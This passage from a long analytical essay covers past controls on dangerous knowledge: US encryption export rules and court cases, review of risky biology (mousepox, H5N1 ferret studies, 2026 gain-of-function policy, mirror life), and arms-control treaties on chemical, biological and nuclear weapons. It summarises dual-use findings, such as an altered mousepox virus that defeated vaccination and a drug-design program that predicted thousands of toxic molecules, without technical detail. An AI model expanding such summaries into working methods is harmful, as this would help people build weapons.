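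Meanwhile, the programmer Philip Zimmermann had written Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT's publishing house printed the program's source code (the instructions as a programmer writes them) as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the book.

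### What the courts decided

Officials accepted that people could export a printed program, but still required a licence for the same program in electronic form. Two professors challenged this rule. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a student at the University of California, Berkeley, and in 1992 the State Department told him that Snuffle was a defence article. Peter Junger taught law in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his course website.

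| Date | Court | Decision | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Federal district court, California (Bernstein) | Source code is speech, and the munitions rules unlawfully restrained it | The government moved most encryption to Commerce Department rules |
| August 1997 | The same court | The new rules were also unconstitutional | The injunction did not take effect during the appeal |
| July 1998 | Federal district court, Ohio (Junger) | Source code is not protected speech | The Sixth Circuit reversed it in 2000 |
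| May 1999 | Ninth Circuit panel (Bernstein) | Agreed with the California court | The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 |
| April 2000 | Sixth Circuit (Junger) | The First Amendment protects source code | The ruling stands, but the court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful |

The Ninth Circuit panel divided two to one. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy* quotes Judge Betty Fletcher's comparison of source code to the equations of mathematicians and the graphs of economists. She wrote that if the government requires people to obtain a licence before they speak, it must rule on applications quickly and be ready to prove to a judge that it needs to suppress the speech. The panel also held that the courts could not separate the rules on source code from those on other encryption products, according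 to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). The decision therefore threatened the whole system of encryption rules.

Bernstein's case left no appeal ruling that code is speech, although people often cite it as having settled the question. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* withdrew the panel's opinion and granted a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules before those judges could hear the case, which went back to the district court. In October 2002 the government backed away from its remaining rules in court, and the judge later dismissed the suit because there was no dispute ready for a decision.

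Junger's case did produce a ruling, though a narrow one. According to *First Amendment Watch*, a column in the *American Journalism Review*, the Ohio judge had reasoned that people write encryption code to do a job, not to communicate ideas. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit rejected this because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. But the judges added that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it. They did not apply this test, and told the lower court to reconsider the case under the government's new rules. As with the hydrogen bomb article in 1979, the government had changed course before a higher court could rule on whether it had the power it claimed.

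### How long control lasted, and why it ended

The government relaxed its export controls in steps. In 1998 it allowed freer export of products with 56-bit keys, but customers around the world by then wanted 128-bit keys. On 14 January 2000 it largely stopped basing export decisions on key length. Companies could export ordinary retail products after a single review, which was supposed to take thirty days, and people who published free source code only had to notify the government. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

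Diffie and Landau judge that export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the policy's fifty years. That seems to give the policy too much credit, because for much of that time few people outside governments wanted encryption. Inman recalled that companies adopted it far more slowly than he had expected, and said of the period after 1977, "You had a supply but no demand for it." Americans who did want it could buy DES products, and the NSA had certified more than 400 of these by 1986.

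Export controls had the most effect in the 1990s, when ordinary software began to need strong encryption but could not easily be exported with it. They probably delayed the wide civilian use of strong encryption by five to ten years. Controls on ideas had much less effect. Secrecy at GCHQ gave the agencies a lead of a few years, and the secrecy orders of 1978 lasted only months.

Diffie and Landau say the controls weakened security for Americans and increased the risk that foreign companies would win customers who cared about it, but they do not estimate the cost. Wallerstein had pointed out in 1982 that excessive secrecy might harm national security, because businesses would need good encryption against foreign sabotage. By 2014 Inman, the official who had tried hardest to restrict the research, largely agreed. He mentioned the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter and said that if he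 were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect such information.

Independent rediscovery ended control over the ideas, and free-speech law made that control very difficult to restore. These obstacles alone do not explain why control over products collapsed around 2000, because the export rules had survived both since the 1970s. The biggest change was in demand for encryption. Companies could not trade over the internet without it, and the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but the government's rules had made that software insecure. In 1999 a bill to loosen the rules passed all five House committees that dealt with it, and the administration gave way before the full House could vote.

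Software had also become easy to copy. The rules assumed that an identifiable company made and sold each program, but by the late 1990s volunteers in many countries were writing software together and giving it away. If an American program was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. Allies weakened the controls too. After reports that an American-led network was intercepting commercial communications, European governments became keener on encryption, and in June 2000 the European Union ended export controls on it among its members and close partners. The United States followed within weeks.

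### What the delay was worth to the agencies

The intelligence agencies benefited from every year that foreign governments used ciphers the agencies could break, so they never needed to keep cryptography from the public forever. Armies replace cipher machines slowly. In 1982 some American equipment in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. If foreign governments were as slow to replace their machines, keeping them unaware of a weakness for even a few years could have been valuable.

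Even 40-bit encryption would have been a nuisance to intelligence agencies if enough people had used it. An interception system must determine within a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording, which is difficult if the message is encrypted. Rules that discouraged companies from building in any encryption therefore helped the agencies more than one would expect given how weak the permitted keys were.

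In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler predicted that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as outsiders learned more. Bomgardner concludes that the NSA nevertheless went on doing its job successfully. That conclusion might be expected from an official history, and it does not clearly support the controls. The delay may have given the agency time to adapt, or public cryptography may never have been as dangerous as the agency feared. Inman's account of weak demand favours the second explanation for the 1980s. In the 1990s, when demand was strong, the export rules probably did keep some foreign messages readable for longer. The contents of those messages are still largely secret, so outsiders cannot weigh their value against the drawbacks of the rules.

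## Can reviewers spot dangerous biology before it is done?

The NSA's reviewers missed RSA in a field of only a few dozen researchers. Biology has far more researchers, and no agency knows in advance what they will find. Still, since the 1970s scientists and governments have tried to judge which experiments would be dangerous, more openly than in any other field. Records of some of these experiments show what people expected, what they found and what they then decided.

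### The Asilomar pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, but postponed the experiment when colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories around the world to put off two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment until someone had assessed the risks, and scientists generally complied.

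About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They feared that some combinations of genes might turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one, but they had almost no data. They agreed to keep deferring a few experiments and restart the rest, with stricter precautions for work they thought riskier, including sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to live outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines.

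The accidents that people feared did not happen, and NIH relaxed most of the rules within a few years. The guidelines themselves have lasted nearly fifty years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and cut red tape for low-risk research.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will stop for a while when they cannot yet judge a danger. But stopping was easy, because the pause lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments and hardly any company had money at stake. The meeting is much weaker evidence that scientists can identify weapons uses, since the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. At the time, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use the techniques discussed at the meeting.

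### The mousepox surprise

In the late 1990s Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Canberra were trying to control the mouse plagues that damage Australian grain harvests. They hoped to make the mice infertile with an altered mousepox virus, which does not infect people. To strengthen the effect, they added a gene they expected to boost antibody production. The altered virus also shut down another part of the immune response. It killed mice of a strain that normally survives mousepox, including about half of those the team had vaccinated.

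Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, so the result suggested that someone might be able to make a smallpox virus that overcame the vaccine. The team discussed whether to publish and went ahead in early 2001, partly to warn others.

A reviewer reading the original proposal would have seen a plan for pest control with a virus that is harmless to people. But later in 2001 two other Canberra immunologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that earlier published experiments had made the result predictable. Relevant papers are easier to find once you know the result, so this does not prove that a panel would have found them. If Müllbacher and Lobigs were right, though, the information was available and nobody had a reason to put it together. Asking a specialist directly how the virus might become more dangerous would have given them a reason to do so.

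### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin wanted to know whether that could change. In 2011 each had an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had funded both projects.

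Here the researchers were looking for the dangerous result, so an official reading the grant applications could have come close to specific foresight. But the US government did not ask its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity about the risk of misuse until both teams had written up their results. On 20 December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers began a voluntary pause, which they intended to last sixty days but which lasted a year.

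At the end of March 2012, the board met again to consider revised papers and changed its mind. It supported publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The new version of Fouchier's paper made it clearer that ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. Members also heard that health officials could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses, and nobody had found a workable way to share the missing details only with the people who needed them. The board had reversed its advice about the same experiments in about a hundred days, which suggests that even experts reviewing a finished result may not reach a stable judgement about its danger.

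The Dutch government relied on export law instead. It told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting dual-use technology, so he needed a licence. He threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest and received it in April. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving the main legal question open, as in the American cryptography cases.

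Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, argued that the benefits of such experiments outweighed the risks because a pandemic was more likely to start in nature. In *The Fauci factor*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a committed opponent of this research, objects that nobody had carried out a risk-benefit analysis before the controversy began, and that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. His first objection is hard to answer, but his second is weaker. He points out that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, which tells us little about whether experiments on flu help people prepare for flu.

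### How a list works, and what it misses

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use biology in March 2012, just as the board was reconsidering the papers. The policy applied to federally funded research only if the answer to two questions was yes:

1. Does the project use one of 15 listed agents or toxins?
2. Can the researchers or officials reasonably expect one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist a vaccine?

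With a list like this, an administrator can answer the first question in minutes, and two universities will usually get the same answer. Researchers can also tell whether the rules cover their work, which Hellman could not do in his dealings with the NSA.

But a project escapes review if it misses either half of the list. The list included highly pathogenic bird flu, so the rules would have covered a repeat of the ferret experiments. It left out the virus behind the SARS outbreak of 2003. It also left out mousepox, so the rules would not have covered a repeat of the Canberra experiment, which officials had known about for eleven years. The second question has a different weakness. It depends on what someone expects, so Jackson and Ramshaw could have answered no in good faith.

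Later policies moved away from the original list.

| Date | Measure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Policy for federal agencies | 15 agents and toxins, seven effects |
| 2014 | Policy for universities and other institutions | The same list |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | Funding pause | Experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Special review before funding | Enhanced versions of pathogens that might cause a pandemic |
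| May 2024 | Combined policy | A longer list of agents and nine effects, plus enhanced pandemic pathogens |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready |
| July 2026 | Current policy | Any biological agent, seven outcomes |

The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents and discoveries in government laboratories, including forgotten vials of smallpox. New evidence of misuse played little part. As at Asilomar, officials were reacting to a danger they could already imagine.

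### The rules in late 2026

The US Government's current policy applies to any microbe, toxin or similar material that can harm people, animals, plants or supplies. It lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it evade immunity or detection, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the consequences could seriously harm society. They may fund a project that only "could potentially" have such an outcome if the independent national board finds that the project falls outside the ban.

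In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the move away from lists because they can never cover everything biologists may come up with. He also notes that most of the seven categories already appeared in the National Academy of Sciences report of 2004, so the government has added many more organisms than new kinds of concern.

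Wider coverage makes the rule harder to apply. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's analysis, warns that institutions will need defensible ways to tell a substantial risk from a mere potential. For instance, biologists often adapt human viruses to infect mice, which changes the range of species the viruses infect. Whether that is routine or forbidden depends on a judgement about what the work might lead to. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it less clear what the government will fund.

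The new policy would cover the mousepox experiment, but a reviewer would still have had to foresee the result to stop it. If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition of banned research, the policy requires the lead scientist to stop at once and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

The system for judging borderline projects was still incomplete in autumn 2026. The policy contains two deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the shorter deadline, which passed on 17 November. Until NIH sets its own requirements, projects it has already flagged stay on hold, even those that may prove harmless. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries as late as 16 November, still advised institutions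 to watch for the guidance.

### Searching for ten projects among ten thousand

Even a good definition leaves reviewers with a problem of numbers. In the earlier example they caught eight of ten dangerous projects, which was probably generous. Suppose instead that a funder receives 10,000 proposals, ten of them dangerous, and that its reviewers catch six and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest. The share of flagged projects that really are dangerous is

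cD ÷ (cD + w(N − D))

where N is the number of proposals, D the number of dangerous ones, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and w the share of harmless ones that they wrongly flag. Here that is 6 ÷ (6 + 499.5), or about 1.2 per cent. The reviewers flag about 506 projects, six of them rightly, and miss four.

This happens because harmless projects are far more common than dangerous ones. Even if reviewers halved their rate of false alarms, only about one flag in 43 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, reviewers could wrongly flag only six of the 9,990 harmless projects.

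A second panel can make the process much fairer. If it studies the 506 flagged projects closely, clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones and recognises five of the six dangerous ones, the funder restricts about 30 projects, five of them dangerous. But five dangerous projects now go ahead instead of four, because the second panel clears one by mistake and never sees the four that were not flagged.

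An audit can catch some of the dangerous projects that the first reviewers miss. The 2026 policy lets the national board check up to a quarter of the statements scientists make each year declaring that their work is not a concern. In the example, a quarter of the unflagged proposals is about 2,370 files, which would include, on average, one of the four missed projects. Auditors as good as the first reviewers would recognise it six times in ten. In practice they would probably do worse, because competent people have already read and passed these projects. If the danger is a surprise result, as it was with mousepox, the file may contain no sign of it.

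### Reviewing before, during and after the work

Refusing to fund a project is the only form of review that can prevent the knowledge from being produced. It suits research like the ferret experiments, where applicants are trying to produce the worrying result. Microbiologists object that it also stops useful work. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the professional society ASM argues that the 2026 policy's broad categories could hamper the response to future outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. That is a good way to reduce the risk of accidents, but it would not prevent misuse by someone who reads the published paper.

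The policy also leaves a gap in its coverage of privately funded research. It requires institutions that receive federal life-science funds to report every year any privately funded work of this kind, but only encourages other institutions to adopt similar checks.

Review during the experiment is the best chance to catch surprises, because the result exists but only a few people know it. In Canberra, a rule like the American one would have brought in officials before the team wrote its paper. However, the system depends on a report from the person who has most to lose by making it. Suppose a laboratory head thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone else will notice the danger. The penalty for staying silent, five years without federal funds, would have to be more than ten times as bad as stopping the project to be reason enough to report. Most scientists are surely more honest, but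 a team can sincerely persuade itself that an awkward result is unimportant.

At publication, reviewers can judge an actual result. A delay is also easy to reverse, and both bird flu papers appeared within about six months of the board's first advice. But knowledge is harder to contain once a paper is ready to publish. Fouchier had described his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, three months before the board recommended leaving out the details. Withholding a paper may also keep a warning from people who could prepare a defence, and the Canberra team published partly to give such a warning. In addition, an American rule does not bind foreign journals.

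Publication review is therefore a last resort, and it works best when someone in the laboratory has already raised concerns. Since all three kinds of review will miss some projects, the US government has added controls on research inputs. Under guidance that NIH issued on 13 November 2026, researchers with federal grants must, from 13 July 2027, buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new screening standard.

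### Mirror life: a warning before the capability

In one recent case, scientists recognised the danger of mirror organisms at least a decade before anyone could create one. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms.

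In December 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes the 299-page technical report that accompanied the warning. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. Viruses that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it either, and most antibiotics would probably fail. Several of the scientists had hoped to build mirror organisms but changed their minds when they studied the consequences.

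Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first warning about mirror life to 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China later funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. The 2024 warning included detailed evidence and came from people who were giving up a goal of their own, as Berg had done.

Institutions responded fairly quickly. Scientists discussed mirror life in February 2025 at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board described the risks of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high" and called for a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In June, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara,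 2026) described scientists who expect the technology to arrive and were campaigning to ban or heavily restrict work on it. A footnote in the US policy of July 2026 then put the creation of mirror organisms under the policy's funding ban. Experts met again in Singapore at the end of September.

The American funding ban came nineteen months after the 2024 warning. Szilard's campaign for secrecy took nearly as long, but the warning time for fission was only 86 days. The 2024 warning estimated that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and Ireland reports estimates of 10 to 30 years. The time may be shorter if AI speeds up the research, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026.

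Mirror life is also unusually easy to give up. A mirror bacterium would have hardly any practical use beyond the achievement of making it, and no army or industry is known to want one. A ban on making one is therefore the kind of blanket control that is easiest to defend. The response is weak evidence that governments would act as readily against research that promised a new vaccine or a military advantage.

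Nobody can be sure that a mirror organism is dangerous without creating one. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, says British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Reviewers usually ask whether a project's benefits justify its risks. When the benefits are this small, they can reasonably say no even if the risk is quite uncertain.

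There is still no binding international ban on making mirror organisms, and scientists disagree about which steps towards making one should be prohibited. Individual mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. More than twenty approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, among them etelcalcetide, which doctors give to some dialysis patients. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

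Either group's results could help someone make a mirror organism, even if the group has no wish to make one. The Straits Times article proposes increasing scrutiny as researchers begin to combine the two kinds of work. Reviewers would have to track what both fields can already do, because a panel that judged each proposal separately could approve every step except the last.

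## Which controls have lasted without foreseeing the weapon?

A panel that reviews experiments needs some idea of where each one may lead. Some international rules can be applied without that judgement because they forbid a hostile purpose or restrict a material that every weapon of a certain kind requires. Several have been in force for about half a century. They have sometimes failed badly, but usually because a government ignored or evaded them, rather than because somebody invented a weapon they did not cover.

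### Rules that forbid a purpose

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an American think tank's review of past arms agreements, treats this as a loophole. The delegates had foreseen gas weapons, but their rule covered only one way of delivering them.

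The Geneva Protocol of 1925 used broader words and banned both poison gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare". Lawyers now read this to include viruses and rickettsiae, a group of unusually small bacteria. Biologists were already studying both in 1925, although *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes them as unknown then. The ban has still clearly widened as the science advanced. Its main weakness was that it forbade only the use of these weapons. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also declared that it would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it.

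The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins of a type, or in a quantity, that has no peaceful justification. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers microbes made by techniques that nobody had thought of in 1972.

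This wording soon mattered, because biologists were working with recombinant DNA. In 1986 the members acknowledged worries about genetic engineering and reaffirmed that the ban applied to it. They did so again in 2016, declaring that the ban covers all agents, natural or artificial, according to *Science and technology*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty has 189 members and no end date, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*.

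The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works in a similar way. It defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by NACWC, India's authority for the treaty. That definition alone would outlaw the chlorine in a waterworks, so the treaty exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended as a weapon counts as one, whether or not it appears on a list.

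Inspectors can judge whether a poison is a chemical weapon even if no chemist has described or predicted it. Ten grams in a hospital laboratory that is testing antidotes would probably be legal, but ten tonnes in an army's shed beside empty artillery shells would be a chemical weapon.

### Nerve agents and the limits of lists

In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for new insecticides when he made tabun, the first nerve agent. It was too poisonous to people for farmers to use. German firms had to report inventions of possible military value, so the army soon learned of it, and Germany later produced thousands of tonnes. In the early 1950s British pesticide chemists came across another family of nerve agents that was even more toxic.

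The Geneva Protocol banned the use of tabun in war eleven years before Schrader made it. A reviewer of his insecticide project in 1936 could not have said what weapon it would produce. By the 1950s governments had good reason to expect that similar research might produce more nerve agents, but the only sure way to prevent that was to control all of it, and farmers wanted the insecticides.

Germany never used nerve agents against the Allies. CNAS attributes such restraint mainly to fear of reprisal, and notes that Germany used poison gas extensively during the war, but only on people who could not retaliate in kind. The law covered the new weapon, but fear probably did more to prevent its use in battle.

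The Novichok agents, which Soviet chemists began developing in the 1970s, show a different weakness. Russian chemists described the programme in the press in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, but governments left the agents off its lists. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add the agents to the lists, the first such change since the treaty took effect in 1997.

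Novichok agents had always been illegal as weapons, because a ban based on purpose can cover a weapon that nobody has foreseen. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, which contains the treaty's lists, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The lists tell governments what they must declare and inspectors what to check, so routine inspection still depends on somebody foreseeing the weapon. For 22 years the inspection system had no routine way to look for Novichoks, a known family of nerve agents.

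Members can extend the lists without waiting for an attack. The criteria in the *Annex on Chemicals* allow them to add a chemical because its structure closely resembles that of a listed one and they expect it to behave similarly. They were probably slow to add the Novichok agents partly because other people could have learned from a public list what to make.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, who worked at a small American drug-design company, and three colleagues reported that a program for finding medicines could also be used to design poisons. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents, and many were new. The company had used such software for years but considered this misuse only when it was invited to speak at a conference on weapons threats.

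The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and turning a computer's prediction into a usable weapon would take much more work. Many of the molecules may be impossible to make, or less toxic than the program predicted. Even so, no committee could investigate and list new chemicals as fast as a program can generate them. The report therefore shows a weakness in inspections that rely on lists, but the legal ban still applies, since any of the 40,000 molecules would be a chemical weapon if somebody made it for that purpose.

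### A complete ban that a member ignored

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of three governments that looked after its official documents. It then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Senior biologists had persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering might produce better weapons. The programme's funding also helped rebuild Soviet biology, which Lysenko's supporters had wrecked.

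The *Biological Weapons Convention* entry in an online encyclopedia describes a well-funded, intensive Soviet biological weapons programme throughout the 1970s and 1980s. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, writes that the Soviet Union "supposedly" closed the programme in 1992.

The treaty's wording plainly outlawed everything Biopreparat was doing, but the treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. A scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme from the inside, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

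The treaty may even have made cheating more attractive, since a secret arsenal is worth more if rivals have destroyed theirs. Soviet officials seem to have suspected that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have eased that suspicion, but talks on adding them to the treaty collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have moved slowly even on monitoring scientific developments. At a review conference that ended in December 2022, they decided to develop a mechanism to assess new research and advise governments. Almost three years later, the BWC Working Group's final report was still a draft (*Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025).

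The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does have inspectors, has a better record. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and it is much harder for inspectors to find hidden weapons than to count declared ones.

### Controlling uranium instead of physics

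A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whatever its design. A government that tracks these materials does not have to foresee how bomb designs will improve or judge what any physicist is thinking.

The Baruch Plan was the first attempt at worldwide control of the mines and plants an atomic bomb programme needs. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage them. Most of the plan came from Barnard, Oppenheimer and their colleagues, but Baruch added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Within days the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and arrange controls later.

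The talks had failed by the end of the year. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the failure overdetermined. The two governments expected different things from an agreement, their interests conflicted around the world, and they had mistrusted each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading much into one outcome that a single shock might have changed. Still, the negotiators failed to reach an agreement even though they knew exactly what the weapon was and what it had done to two cities.

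The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was less restrictive. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons. The others promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear materials, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. They could still enrich uranium and separate plutonium as long as inspectors could check what happened to the material.

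The inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping. For each plant they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 750. It should have 550 left. If the inspectors measure only 545, 5 kilograms appear to be missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb, so a loss of 5 would be worrying. But if the measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent of the plutonium received, or 8 kilograms, the shortfall may be only a measurement error. In a plant ten times as large, the same percentage error could hide the loss of 80 kilograms, roughly enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also uses cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has opened a store between visits.

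In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. In 1975 there were about seven, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb. There are nine now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The slow spread of the bomb is probably the best evidence that states can restrain a dangerous technology for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that controls on materials were responsible. Kennedy was warning the public and may have chosen a gloomy forecast of how many countries would get the bomb. Many countries that could have built one also had an American or Soviet promise of protection. India, Pakistan and Israel, which did want the bomb, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test.

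### What the centrifuge changed

Controlling materials works best if making them requires a plant that is hard to build and hide. The plants that enriched uranium for the first American bombs were enormous. A gas centrifuge does the same job by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and a building full of centrifuges is small and uses little power.

American officials saw early that gas centrifuges could help spread nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* includes a study by Union Carbide, a government contractor, which found that a small secret centrifuge plant could supply a few bombs without too much difficulty. The study also found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build such a plant, though it would need foreign help to build it quickly.

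In 1960 the Secretary of State and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission set out to put centrifuge research itself under secrecy and export controls, according to the National Security Archive. They needed the cooperation of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, and the governments reached an understanding that year. The officials already knew what weapon the research could help produce, how it could do so, and most of the countries doing the work. Reviewers of new science usually lack this information.

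The understanding remained in force, but the National Security Archive notes that it could not stop A. Q. Khan. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company in the early 1970s, stole centrifuge designs, and took them home in 1975. Pakistan used them to build a bomb, and the technology later reached Iran. The secrecy had lasted about fifteen years before the theft, a useful delay but much shorter than the life of the treaty it was supposed to support.

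Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that centrifuge secrecy no longer mattered much. From the history of about twenty national programmes, he concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or parts that exporters could withhold. The tools needed to make one had once been the best available, but ordinary manufacturing caught up in the 1970s and 1980s. In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, he said that the remaining obstacle was knowing how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had failed because they lacked this knowledge. He wanted governments to pay more attention to why states seek the bomb.

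The presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, however, describes Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea as unable to make centrifuges by themselves and dependent on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. If this is right, export controls can still hinder the countries of most concern, and each purchase gives foreign intelligence services a chance to notice the programme.

The two accounts can be reconciled, since a government with fifteen years to spare might develop its own centrifuge, while one in a hurry would buy parts. Kemp's examples of countries that developed centrifuges alone but stopped short of a bomb include Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries, so they are weak evidence about poorer states. But his main point, that a control on equipment weakens as the equipment becomes ordinary, seems correct. Nobody in 1970 could have known how long that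 would take. Limits on the computing power used to train AI might weaken in a similar way.

Kemp also observes that most countries able to make centrifuges have not gone on to build nuclear weapons. He thinks they value good relations with the United States and other countries more than a weapon they don't urgently need. If so, input control has lasted partly because few governments tried very hard to defeat it.

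### Bans made before armies relied on the weapon

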